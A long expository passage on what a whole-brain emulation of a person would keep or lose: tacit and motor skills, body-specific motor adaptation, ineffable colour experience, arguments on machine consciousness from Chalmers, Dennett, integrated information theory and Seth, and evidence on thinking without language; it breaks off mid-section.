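Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell covers very different cases. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted them by the reason people cannot put the knowledge into words.

Collins calls knowledge relational when people could put it into words but have not because of how they deal with one another. They may be keeping a secret, assume that everyone knows, or not realise that a detail matters. In the early 1970s, he studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded from published papers alone; those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. A good scan of one of these scientists should contain most of what she knew, including habits whose importance she had never noticed, but it would not contain what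 she relied on a colleague to know.

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. A rider can't use Polanyi's steering rule because she would fall before working out the answer. Collins pointed out that if gravity were weak enough, a bicycle would topple so slowly that she could follow the rule consciously. So the knowledge can be described in principle, and an engineer can build a machine that applies it. A scan would contain the part of this knowledge held in the scanned tissue, but the cyclist's balance also depends on her limbs and spinal cord.

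Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to locate. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, but also has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, and who should wait when two riders meet at a narrow bridge. The customs behind these judgments differ between cities and change over time. Collins thinks the community holds this knowledge, and that individuals share in it only while they keep taking part in that community.

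A scan would presumably capture the cyclist's sense of these customs as it stood when she died. An emulation started 30 years later would be like someone returning from a long absence who still followed customs that others had dropped. It could catch up if it could learn and if people would ride with it. On a stronger reading of Collins, even a perfect scan would leave something out, because the right way to pass on a bridge depends on what other riders accept. That seems correct, but the cyclist's own brain never contained the other riders' agreement either. The argument therefore doesn't show that copying loses anything from the brain, though the copy could lose her place among the riders.

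### Where the nervous system stores skills

No single structure holds the whole of a skill. The motor cortex can hold part of it, since mice lost their balance on a turning rod when researchers shrank synapses there. But in 2015, Risa Kawai, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that rats trained to press a lever twice with a precise pause in between could still do it after the team removed their motor cortex. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training failed to learn the task. The motor cortex may therefore help the brain learn some skills that lower structures then carry out. People depend more on the motor cortex than rats do, especially for their hands, so their skills may not become independent of it to the same extent.

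The basal ganglia matter for many practised movements. Oudman and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients with Huntington's disease showed no sign of learning to follow a moving target, a skill that amnesic patients learned normally.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of a person's neurons and helps with timing and with correcting movements. Rabbits can learn to blink at a tone that comes just before a puff of air to the eye. If researchers damage one small nucleus in the cerebellum, the rabbits lose the learned blink but still blink at the puff.

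Even the spinal cord can learn. In a study published in 1989, Jonathan Wolpaw and Chong Lee rewarded monkeys for strengthening or weakening a simple leg reflex similar to the knee jerk. They then anaesthetised the animals and cut the cord above the reflex circuit. The effect of the training remained, so part of the memory trace had to lie in the cord, although the brain had helped put it there.

James Grau and colleagues showed that the spinal cord can also learn without the brain. They cut the spinal cords of rats and shocked one hind leg whenever it dropped. Over time the leg stayed raised, which reduced the shocks. This did not happen in rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position. Cats with severed spinal cords have also learned either to step on a treadmill or to stand, depending on which they practised.

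A scan of the cortex alone would therefore miss the fine timing that the cerebellum supplies and much of the cyclist's habit of braking early at the bend. It might still support a fluent account of the ride if it included the hippocampus. A scan of the whole brain without the spinal cord would lose her trained reflex settings and the stepping circuits, whose counterparts Eon's fly model also lacked. The stepping circuits are probably similar from person to person, so builders could perhaps substitute a generic human version, but the reflex settings reflect her own training. However, the known examples of learning in the cord are simple. Nobody has shown that it stores a complex skill such as playing the piano, so a brain-only scan would probably keep most of what is individual about her skills.

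### An arm of the wrong weight

Even a scan that included the spinal cord would capture skills that suit one particular body. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, studied how people adjust when the forces on an arm change. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and moved it to targets 10 centimetres away. During training, motors pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity. For one group, the force was

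f_x = −10.1 v_x − 11.2 v_y

f_y = −11.2 v_x + 11.1 v_y

where v_x and v_y are the hand's velocities in metres per second along two directions at right angles, and the forces are in newtons. There is no force on a resting hand, so people could not feel it before they moved. If the hand moves at 0.4 metres per second in the x direction, the robot pushes back with 4.0 newtons and sideways with 4.5.

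At first the hand veered off course, stopped, and made a second movement to the target, which left a hook-shaped path. Over 1,000 movements with the force on, the paths straightened until they looked much like normal reaches, although the researchers had never asked for straight paths. People did not seem aware that they were adapting. By the end, many said they no longer felt the force.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also left the motors off for some training movements, without warning. The hand then veered in roughly the opposite direction, an after-effect that grew with practice. People who had only stiffened their arms would not have made such errors, so the participants must have learned to predict the force and push against it. The researchers call this learned prediction an internal model. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, a 2022 study of 22 people, also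 found after-effects, but they did not form the near-mirror image that standard models predict, which is a problem for the mathematics of those models.

The learning also carried over to a part of the workspace where people had never met the force. To find out what they had learned, the researchers used a second force that depended on the speed of the shoulder and elbow joints instead of the speed of the hand. The two forces were almost identical in the training area but very different in the new one. The after-effects in the new area fitted a model based on joints and muscles better than one based on the hand's position in space, so what people learned was tied to their own arms.

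Suppose that an emulation of one of these people controls a simulated arm with twice the mass of the original. For simplicity, take only the elbow, moving horizontally without friction. To give the forearm an angular acceleration a, the brain must command a torque (turning force) of

τ = I · a

where I is the forearm's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned. For the typical forearm in Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's simulation, which weighs 1.52 kilograms, I is about 0.074 kg·m². The heavier forearm has the same shape, so its moment of inertia is 2I, and the same torque gives it an acceleration of only

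τ / 2I = a / 2

A command meant to turn the elbow by 30° would turn it by 15°, or by 60° if the forearm were half its original weight.

A living arm would miss by less, because springy muscles and reflexes pull it back towards the planned path. The emulation would have this correction only if its builders also simulated muscles and reflexes. Even then, its first reaches would probably be late and crooked, because in a real reach each joint's movement disturbs the other.

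Practice could restore much of the skill. In the experiment, people returned to nearly the same straight paths under the new forces, which suggests that the plan for the hand's path is separate from the forces needed to carry it out. An emulation would presumably keep the plan and have to relearn the forces, perhaps over several hundred movements. People make similar adjustments as their limbs grow and whenever they pick up a heavy object. *Visual Feedback Is Not Necessary for the Learning of Novel Dynamics* reports that people can adapt without seeing the hand. The emulation might therefore not need good simulated vision, but it would need a sense of where its arm was.

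This relearning, like forming new memories, would require working rules for how connections change, above all in the cerebellum. Maurice Smith and Shadmehr reported in 2005 that patients with cerebellar degeneration had trouble adapting to such forces, while patients with Huntington's disease could still adapt.

The builders could avoid the relearning here by doubling every torque before it reaches the arm. But if the new arm were also longer, or its muscles attached in different places, they would need a correction that changed with the arm's position. It would be simpler to measure the person's limbs while she was alive and simulate those.

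### How much of the body to model

To keep a skill usable, the builders can match the old body, translate the commands or let the copy practise. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether preserving the person also requires a model of her original body, and set out two positions.

Supporters of a detailed body model point out that people deprived of sensation or movement develop problems, which suggests that a brain needs normal contact with a body to stay stable. They add that learning tunes both the brain and the spinal cord to the length and weight of a person's limbs, and that hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly affect the brain. On this view, a copy without these chemicals could have the wrong temperament or drives, even if it had all the right memories.

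The opposing view is that a person's identity rests on long-term memories and personality traits, which the brain holds, while hormonal influences and changes of mood are passing states that come mainly from the rest of the body. People who lose limbs or organs, or who use cochlear implants in place of damaged inner ears, remain who they are. The brain also has orderly maps of the senses and muscles that engineers could connect to an artificial body. To be adequate, that body would only need to supply sensations and carry out actions, provided the emulated brain could adapt to it.

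The force-field results support parts of both positions. They show that movement is tuned to a particular arm, but that a healthy nervous system can retune itself within a single experiment. Lost limbs and cochlear implants are good evidence that a person can survive a change of body, but weaker evidence that she could do without most of her body at once, since someone with a cochlear implant still has her own heart, gut and glands.

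The opposing view is least convincing on hormones, because not all hormonal influences pass quickly. An underactive thyroid can leave someone tired and low for years. Most people would still consider her the same person, but a copy permanently in that state would be a poor likeness of someone whose thyroid had worked normally. Builders could measure a person's usual hormone levels and feed them to the model as constants, which might preserve her ordinary mood with much less work than simulating every gland.

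However, constants would not reproduce the cyclist's reactions. When the van came too close, her adrenal glands released adrenaline, her heart sped up and her brain registered the change. A copy with fixed hormone levels and no simulated heart might remember the van and brake early at the bend, but it would lack the bodily part of her fear.

Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better simulations of muscles and movement will settle the dispute by experiment. Such simulations could show how much bodily detail a copy needs to ride a bicycle, or to respond to a fright as the original person did. But the two sides also disagree about whether a change of temperament would make the copy a different person, which better simulations would not settle.

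## Sensory experience, what words leave out of it, and whether a copy would feel it

The cyclist could tell a friend that the lock-keeper's door is green, but "green" covers many shades, and she saw a particular one. Some of that detail never reached her memory, and describing what she remembered would lose more. An emulation reproduces the brain that saw the shade, but how much of this loss it avoids depends on where the detail gets lost. It is a separate question whether a computer model that responds to the door just as she did would experience green at all.

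### Measuring what a description leaves out

Philosophers call an experience ineffable if nobody can fully describe it. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat ineffability as a matter of degree and measure it in bits. They define the richness of an experience as the amount of information in the conscious state, and its ineffability as the amount lost when that state is remembered or put into words.

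Let S be an experience of some general type, such as seeing a colour. Its richness is its Shannon entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of each particular experience s. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask, on average, to find out which experience occurred. If M is the message that describes it, the ineffability is

H(S|M) = H(S) − I(S;M)

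where I(S;M), the mutual information, is how much the message reveals about the experience. A message that settles exactly which experience occurred has an ineffability of zero.

Suppose that a person can tell two million colours apart, that she is equally likely to see any of them, and that she describes each with one of eleven words, such as "green" or "brown". Then

H(S) = log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 20.93 bits

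I(S;M) ≤ log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits

H(S|M) ≥ 20.93 − 3.46 = 17.47 bits

If the eleven words divide the colours equally, each word leaves about 180,000 possible colours. An uneven division increases the average loss of information. If "green" covered half of all colours and the other ten words shared the rest equally, the average loss would be 18.3 bits.

The figure of two million colours is an assumption, but halving it would reduce the loss by only one bit. The assumption that all colours are equally likely matters more, because real surroundings contain far more dull browns and greys than vivid purples. The example also allows only one word. "Dark green, slightly blue, like a wine bottle" would convey more, and a seven-digit number from a paint chart with two million entries would lose nothing. So language can easily carry 21 bits, but the cyclist can't tell the number just by looking at the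 door.

Metzinger and Walde, in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, use work by the philosopher Diana Raffman to explain why words leave out some sensory detail. People can distinguish two very similar shades of turquoise when they see them side by side, but if they see only one of them after a short break, they can't say which it is. Metzinger and Walde think people can reliably re-identify only four exact hues (pure red, yellow, green and blue), although they can distinguish thousands of shades by direct comparison. Much of the detail is therefore lost before anyone tries to describe it.

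### How the brain might discard detail

Ji and colleagues describe the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the activity changes, the point moves along a path that depends on the connections between the neurons and on their inputs. Some points in the space are attractors. Activity that comes close enough to an attractor moves towards it and stays there until something disturbs it. Similarly, the final position of a marble dropped into an egg box shows which hollow it landed in but not where in the hollow it first touched.

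Attractors are useful for holding something in mind. In one study that Ji and colleagues review, researchers trained an artificial network to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. The network developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination. In another, small groups of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice responded to sounds in one to three patterns, switching abruptly between them. A computer program could identify the sound with 86.2% accuracy from these patterns, compared with 87.3% from the full activity. The discarded detail added little to identifying the sounds, though it may have been useful for something else.

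Ji and colleagues propose that human working memory also settles into attractors, and that only these stable states reach the systems for speech and long-term memory. Since many paths end at the same attractor, the attractor carries less information than the path. Words can't restore what is missing. If A is the attractor, then

H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A)

so at least as much is lost by the time of the report as was lost on the way to working memory. Suppose that working memory sorts the two million colours equally into 1,000 shades, a number chosen only for illustration. That step loses 11 bits, and choosing one of eleven words loses another 6.5, which makes the same total of about 17.5.

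The model's equations are compatible with the cyclist experiencing either the whole path or only the attractor. If she experiences the whole path, she briefly has a richer experience than she can remember or report. If she experiences only the attractor, the first 11 bits were never part of her experience, and the only remaining gap is between her memory and her words. Philosophers disagree about whether experience exceeds what a person can access.

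Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, compare the information rates of vision and reading. They cite an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, from a million fibres firing ten times a second. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, or roughly 190 bits per second at eight bits per letter. They call the difference two orders of magnitude, but their figures give a ratio of more than 50,000, or nearly five orders. Much of what the optic nerve carries may never become conscious, and English text contains far less than eight bits of information per letter, so neither figure measures experience. But the gap is so wide that, even after large corrections, a running commentary would carry far less information than the eyes take in.

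### Why a similar listener helps

How much a message conveys also depends on who hears it. Entropy is a poor measure of this because it only tracks whether two things tend to occur together. In Ji and colleagues' example, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis. His thoughts would then predict hers well, even though he has completely misunderstood her.

They therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity. K(s) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the state s and stops. K(s|m) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use the message m as an input. For Alice's experience s and a listener Bob, they show that

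average K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S | m) + K(Alice | Bob) + c

Here "Alice" and "Bob" stand for how each brain produces experiences and messages. K(Alice | Bob) is the length of the shortest program that turns a description of Bob's brain process into a description of Alice's, and c is a constant. H(S | m) is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how Alice's brain works.

The more the two brains differ, the larger K(Alice | Bob) becomes, which raises the upper limit on how much of her experience Bob could miss. Two very different people might still understand each other well about some things, as when people blind from birth learn a good deal about colours from conversation. The result fits the common belief that it is easier to explain an experience to someone similar, but it doesn't prove that every difference makes communication worse.

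An accurate emulation of the cyclist would be an almost ideal listener for her, because K(Alice | Bob) would be close to zero. But H(S | m) would remain, because it is also a lower limit on the average loss. If she told the emulation only that the door was green, it would still have 180,000 shades to choose from.

### What an emulation would keep of the door

A copy made from the cyclist's descriptions would start with only what is left after all these losses, but an emulation would go through the losses itself. If someone showed it the door, its visual system would respond to the exact shade, its working memory would keep a rougher version, and it would say "green". It should lose the same 17 bits as she does, because an emulation that could recite the exact shade from memory would be a poor copy of her.

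For the same reason, an emulation can't recover the shade she saw on Thursday. If her memory kept only a dark, slightly bluish green, that is all the scan can find. The emulation would keep her ability to see fine differences between colours, but not the fine detail of every colour she had seen. To test this ability, researchers could show the emulation pairs of similar paint samples instead of asking it to name colours.

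The emulation would also need suitable eyes. The pigments in the retina vary slightly between people, so colours would look slightly different to the copy through a standard camera, just as its first reaches would miss with a standard arm. If the camera never moved, a faithful emulation looking at a still scene would probably stop seeing the green door. Metzinger and Walde describe experiments in which a single colour fills a person's whole field of view. The colour usually fades within three to six minutes, and five of 16 people in one study reported that their vision stopped altogether for a time. This probably happens because the visual system responds poorly to unchanging input. Small eye movements normally prevent it by shifting the image across the retina.

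### Mary leaves her room

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that this must be a non-physical fact, because Mary already knew all the physical ones. He later gave up this conclusion, but many philosophers still find it hard to say where the argument goes wrong.

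Mary's case also shows that lost information can't fully explain ineffability. If someone sent her the paint-chart number for the tomato, she could use her knowledge to work out its exact shade. No information would be lost in Shannon's sense, yet she still wouldn't know how the tomato looked. Ji and colleagues answer that Mary has memorised how the brain of someone who has seen colours responds to red, but her own brain hasn't acquired that response. They say this is closest to the view of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that Mary gains abilities rather than facts when she leaves the room.

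Lewis, building on work by Laurence Nemirow, argued that knowing what red is like means being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. On this view, Mary is like someone who has read everything about cycling but can't yet ride a bicycle. This explains why lectures couldn't help her, without requiring anything non-physical.

Very fine shades are a problem for this reply. Someone looking at a particular shade of turquoise knows what seeing it is like. But if Metzinger and Walde are right, she can't recognise that exact shade later or recall it, so her knowledge can't consist of those abilities. A defender of Lewis could say it consists of being able to distinguish the shade from similar shades while she sees it. That seems reasonable, though it means this kind of knowledge ends when she looks away.

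The ability reply implies that an emulation of Mary's brain made the day after she sees the tomato would know what red is like, provided the scan captured the physical basis of her new abilities. An emulation made the day before she sees it wouldn't know, although it could explain colour vision perfectly. But if engineers edited the earlier emulation to match the later one, it would know what red is like without having seen it. Lewis similarly thought that experience was the usual way to get these abilities, but that sufficiently precise brain surgery could in principle supply them too.

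Jackson's original conclusion doesn't rule out a copy that feels, even though a scan records only physical facts. Laws of nature could still make non-physical facts about experience depend on physical facts, and those laws would then determine whether the emulation experiences red.

### Dennett's case against ineffable qualia

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how coffee tastes. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Daniel Dennett argued that nothing has the properties philosophers traditionally attribute to qualia, which are supposed to be impossible to describe, private, independent of a person's reactions, and directly known to the person who has them.

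One of Dennett's examples concerns two coffee tasters who used to love their company's coffee and no longer enjoy it. Mr Chase says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed. Mr Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right, since each relies on a memory of the old taste that may itself have changed. If a person can be wrong about whether his own qualia have changed, he doesn't know them directly in the way philosophers had assumed.

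Dennett accepted that experience is hard to describe. He compared the difficulty to describing the edge of a piece of cardboard torn in half. The edge is too irregular for any practical description to capture its shape, but the other half fits it perfectly. Similarly, a person's brain can detect a property that the person can't describe. On this view, which is close to Ji and colleagues' account, ineffability is a practical limit.

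He also thought that people underestimate Mary. He argued that if she really knew everything physical about colour, nobody could trick her with a blue banana, because she would know how her brain should respond to yellow and would notice the difference. He later imagined a robot Mary who isn't allowed to change her own colour system. She builds a complete model of herself, finds out what state the model enters when it sees a red tomato, and puts herself into that state. Critics object that she uses the facts to give herself the experience of red, rather than deducing from them what red is like. That objection seems right as a defence of Jackson, but it matters less for copying, because an emulation's builders would also put a system into a state.

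On Dennett's view, an emulation that recognised red, compared it with other colours, remembered the tomato and reacted to red as the original did would have kept everything about the original's experience of red. Fernando and colleagues sum up his position as "the judgement is the whole show" and reject it. They agree that a person must be able to judge that something is pink to experience pink, but think the judgement leaves out much of what the experience is like, such as the colour's warmth or how strongly it stands out against green. Dennett could count these details as further reactions. He and Fernando and colleagues would still disagree about whether a complete list of reactions leaves anything out.

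If an emulation insisted that it could not put its experience fully into words, that would not settle whether it felt anything. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor may carry a rough estimate of how much detail the brain discarded in reaching it. A person could then correctly report that her experience was richer than she could say. An emulation that computed the same estimate would make the same report, even if it felt nothing.

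### Replacing neurons with chips

The best-known argument that a copy would feel what the original felt comes from David Chalmers, who accepts that experience is more than physical structure. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that a system's experience depends only on its fine-grained functional organisation, meaning how the states of its parts depend on one another and on its inputs. He argues that the alternatives lead to absurd conclusions. His "fading qualia" argument goes as follows.

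1. Suppose that a silicon system could have the same fine-grained organisation as a person but no experience.
2. Engineers could then replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and at every stage she would behave as before.
3. Since she has experiences at the start and none at the end, they must either vanish in one step or fade gradually.
4. If they vanished in one step, swapping a single neuron could turn all her experience on or off. Nothing else in nature is known to work so abruptly.
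5. If they faded, there would be a stage at which she saw a dull pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. She would be rational and conscious but wrong about nearly everything she felt.
6. Neither is plausible, so the silicon system probably does have experiences.

John Searle suggested that a person partway through having her neurons replaced by chips might know that she was going blind but be unable to stop her mouth from saying "I see a red object". Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this thought to occur, because her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips only do what the missing neurons would have done. He also argues that real patients who are blind but deny it are a poor comparison because their reasoning is impaired.

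The argument is weakest where it assumes that a rational, conscious being couldn't be so wrong about her own experience. Every such being we know of has a brain made of neurons, so past cases don't show whether the rule would hold for someone whose brain is half silicon. Anyone who doubts that the final system is conscious already thinks its reports prove nothing. The half-replaced person's reports come from a process with the same organisation, so Chalmers needs a reason to trust hers more. Mogensen raises another objection in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If the boundary of consciousness is vague, and conscious brain activity depends on the whole rather than on a sum of parts, experience could disappear without a stage at which the person is confidently wrong about it.

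Even if the silicon system has experiences, they might differ from the person's. It might see blue where she sees red, for example. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out. He supposes that the two systems do differ in this way and divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must produce a noticeable change. He then imagines installing the silicon version of the circuit replaced in that step in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either circuit to the rest of her brain. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple in front of her should look a different colour to her. But because both circuits do the same job, she won't flinch, hesitate or say that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it very implausible that her experience could change so much, while she was paying full attention, without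 her noticing.

He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly while the brain's functions stay the same. If experience depended on the material as well as the organisation, the colours everyone sees might be changing all the time without anyone noticing.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse him of using a key term in two senses. There is certainly a gap between a change in experience and an experience of change. To notice a change, a person must compare what she sees now with what she remembers, and the set-up guarantees that this comparison will find no difference. Her failure to notice therefore follows from the design of the experiment and can't show that her experience stayed the same. Chalmers concedes that performing the experiment would be pointless, since everyone knows that the subject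 would report a steady red.

Both arguments make it hard to deny that a perfect functional copy would feel what the original felt, because anyone who denies it must accept that experience and judgement can fail to match on a large scale. The arguments don't rule out such a mismatch, and they apply only to very good copies. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, assumes that every element of the upload perfectly reproduces the behaviour of the neuron it replaces, and also duplicates any smaller parts that matter. An emulation that gave all its neurons the same threshold, as the fly model does, would fall far short of this.

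### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory in 2004, starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and specific. He concludes that a conscious system must be made of parts that affect one another so strongly that the whole has causal powers its parts would lack separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures the degree of this integration. Φ depends on the hardware's physical connections, not on the program running on it.

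In a conventional computer, each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, and the same circuits take turns computing the states of different simulated neurons. Tononi and his colleagues worked through a small example in which a simple computer simulates a network with a high Φ. As a physical system, the computer breaks up into many small pieces with very little integration, whichever network it simulates. They conclude that an emulation on such a machine could act exactly like a person without having anything like a person's experience. Hardware whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do might be conscious.

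Supporters of integrated information theory disagree with Chalmers about a step he passes over quickly. After replacing the neurons with tiny agents, he lets the agents take over one another's jobs until a single agent does every job and keeps written records of every neuron's state. He thinks experience would survive because the causal organisation is still there among the records. They think it would be lost at this step. A conventional computer running a brain model is much more like Chalmers's lone agent than like a brain with a chip in place of each neuron, so someone could accept the first part of his argument and still doubt that an emulation would feel anything.

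There are good reasons not to rely on integrated information theory. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large but simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a person. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but many people think this refutes the theory. A large experiment published in 2025 tested the theory against a rival and did not find the lasting synchrony that integrated information theory had predicted at the back of the brain. None of these results directly tests the claim about computers, which could be true even if the rest of the theory is false.

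### Consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different reason to doubt that a computer model would be conscious. In *Being You* (2021) and later work, he argues that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Its most basic predictions concern the body itself, such as its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and help keep it alive. Seth thinks that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation, and that this regulation extends down to individual cells, which must keep rebuilding themselves to survive. If he is right, consciousness may depend on being alive. He presents this as plausible, not established.

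Builders might respond by simulating the cyclist's heart, glands and cell chemistry along with her brain. Seth thinks a simulated metabolism sustains nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about the storm, but argues that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation, and he thinks the same is true of consciousness. We can't tell from the comparison whether consciousness is more like a storm or a computer. All known conscious beings are alive, but this is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, because they all also have nervous systems with a particular kind of organisation.

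Seth also questions whether chips could replace neurons perfectly, because what a neuron does is closely linked to keeping itself alive. If they couldn't, that would not refute Chalmers's principle, which applies only to systems with the same organisation. Mogensen points out that the principle could hold even if only things with neurons and similar cells could have the organisation needed for consciousness. But then someone who hoped to be emulated could take no reassurance from it.

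### Correct reports without the feeling

Suppose an emulation of the cyclist says everything she would have said but has lost some of the feeling. For instance, it complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. This could happen in two ways.

To save computing power, the builders might replace the model of her colour areas with a program that outputs the right colour words, much as the makers of the virtual fly used ready-made controllers for walking. Chalmers's arguments would then give no reason to think that the emulation still saw colours, because its organisation would be different. In an interview about the canal, the emulation might still correctly call the door green and the van white. But a program that only chose among eleven words could not tell two similar turquoises apart. It would also lack the effects of colour that people rarely mention, such as how quickly a red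 light catches the eye. Researchers could detect these losses by comparing the emulation's discriminations and reaction times with recordings of the living woman, or by inspecting the model.

In the other case, the emulation has no shortcuts and matches her fine-grained organisation throughout, but the feeling is missing or weaker. Dennett would say there is no such case, because no difference in feeling could remain once all the reactions were the same. Chalmers thinks it is conceivable but almost certainly doesn't happen. If integrated information theory is right, it should happen on a conventional computer, and nearly all the feeling would be lost. Seth's view also makes it likely, though he hasn't said how much living machinery each feeling needs.

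Questioning the emulation couldn't settle whether it felt the headache, because the same computations would produce the same answers, just as sincerely, either way. A theory of consciousness that had been tested successfully on people and animals might help, particularly if it correctly predicted which processes go with experience in cases where their reports can be checked. Researchers would still have to extend the theory from brains to computers, and the competing theories disagree about that step.

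## Thinking and remembering without language

When the cyclist tells a friend about the van, the words seem to come after the fright and the memory of it. Some philosophers and psychologists think that language is involved much earlier, and that people need it for some kinds of thinking. If they are right, a copy that lost its language would lose much more than the ability to talk. Language could matter while someone is having an experience, while her brain stores it, or when she recalls it later, and she might need words at only one of these stages.

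### Reasoning after a stroke

People with global aphasia, the most severe loss of language after brain damage, can say and understand very little, in speech or in writing. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review cases of people who lost both vocabulary and grammar but could still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believed. If people thought in words, these patients should hardly have been able to do any of this.

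In a study published in 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The men knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, and they could solve sums with brackets. They had lost the ability to use order and structure in sentences but not in arithmetic.

Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Fedorenko and her co-authors describe a language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when someone speaks, listens, reads, writes or follows sign language. These areas respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to real words than to invented ones like "blunker". They stay largely quiet when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what others believe. People with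 Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, show the reverse of aphasia, in that they usually have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

The same paper argues that communication seems to have shaped languages. For example, speakers find a sentence easier when grammatically linked words are close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13. The total is 15 with Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 with two word orders that languages rarely use. This is good evidence that language suits communication, but people could still think with a tool that evolved for talking, so the patients are much better evidence about what a mind can do without words.

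Some studies of patients are less encouraging. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients took a card-sorting test in which they had to work out the rule for themselves. Overall, 70% of the patients sorted at least two of the six categories, but none of those with severe language impairment did. Another test involved putting pictures in order to make a story. Four of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often meaningless and comprehension is poor, and three of them were among the ten worst performers. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well on both tests. The study therefore also supports the view that people can reason without grammar, but it leaves open whether they can reason without the meanings of words.

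A stroke that damages the language network can also damage the nearby areas used for reasoning, so a patient who reasons badly may have damage to both. A single patient who reasons well after losing nearly all language shows that this is possible, however many others fail, provided that his language was tested thoroughly. Fedorenko and her co-authors say that it was. Individual cases are therefore better evidence than averages on whether adults need language to reason.

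People with milder aphasia may still talk to themselves silently. In a pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported frequent inner speech. One man said he saw the words as if on a teleprompter. So good reasoning in patients like these doesn't show that people can think without words.

Nearly all the patients had also used language for decades beforehand. Deaf children whose parents do not sign sometimes spend years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late and the deprivation harms them in many ways. Language may therefore help to develop a mind that can later think without it. An emulation of an adult would start with a mind that had already developed.

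### How often people think in words

People who still have language may not use it for much of their thinking. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades trying to find out how often people think in words. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe it precisely.

For *The phenomena of inner experience* (2008), Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten such moments from each of 30 people. A later paper from the same group, *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019), reports that 28% of the samples contained inner speech. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, gives a figure of about 20 to 25% from random sampling.

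Questionnaires produce much higher numbers. When Heavey and colleagues asked 260 students how often they talked to themselves silently, the average answer was 68% of the time. Hurlburt's group concluded that questionnaires inflate the frequency of inner speech. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024) dispute this in *Comparing incomparables*. One of the questionnaires asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, such as after making a mistake, not how much of the day they spend doing it. Random sampling seems the better guide to a whole day because nobody has to estimate an average from memory. But the 28% is a rough figure because it comes from only 30 people, and individuals differ a great deal.

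Some of the other samples contained mental images, feelings or attention to a sensation. In about a quarter, people reported what Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) call unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She had no sentence in mind and no picture of either vehicle.

Her report shows that she noticed no words, but it can't rule out that her brain was preparing a sentence that never became conscious. Brain imaging makes this less of a worry, since the language areas are quiet during many kinds of thinking, but nobody has shown that they are quiet during every unsymbolized thought. The interview also requires people to describe a wordless thought in words, and they might add detail to it as they do.

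### People with little inner speech

If thinking depended heavily on inner speech, people who have little of it should do badly at many tasks. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested this in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*. They recruited 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little, all from a pool of 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire.

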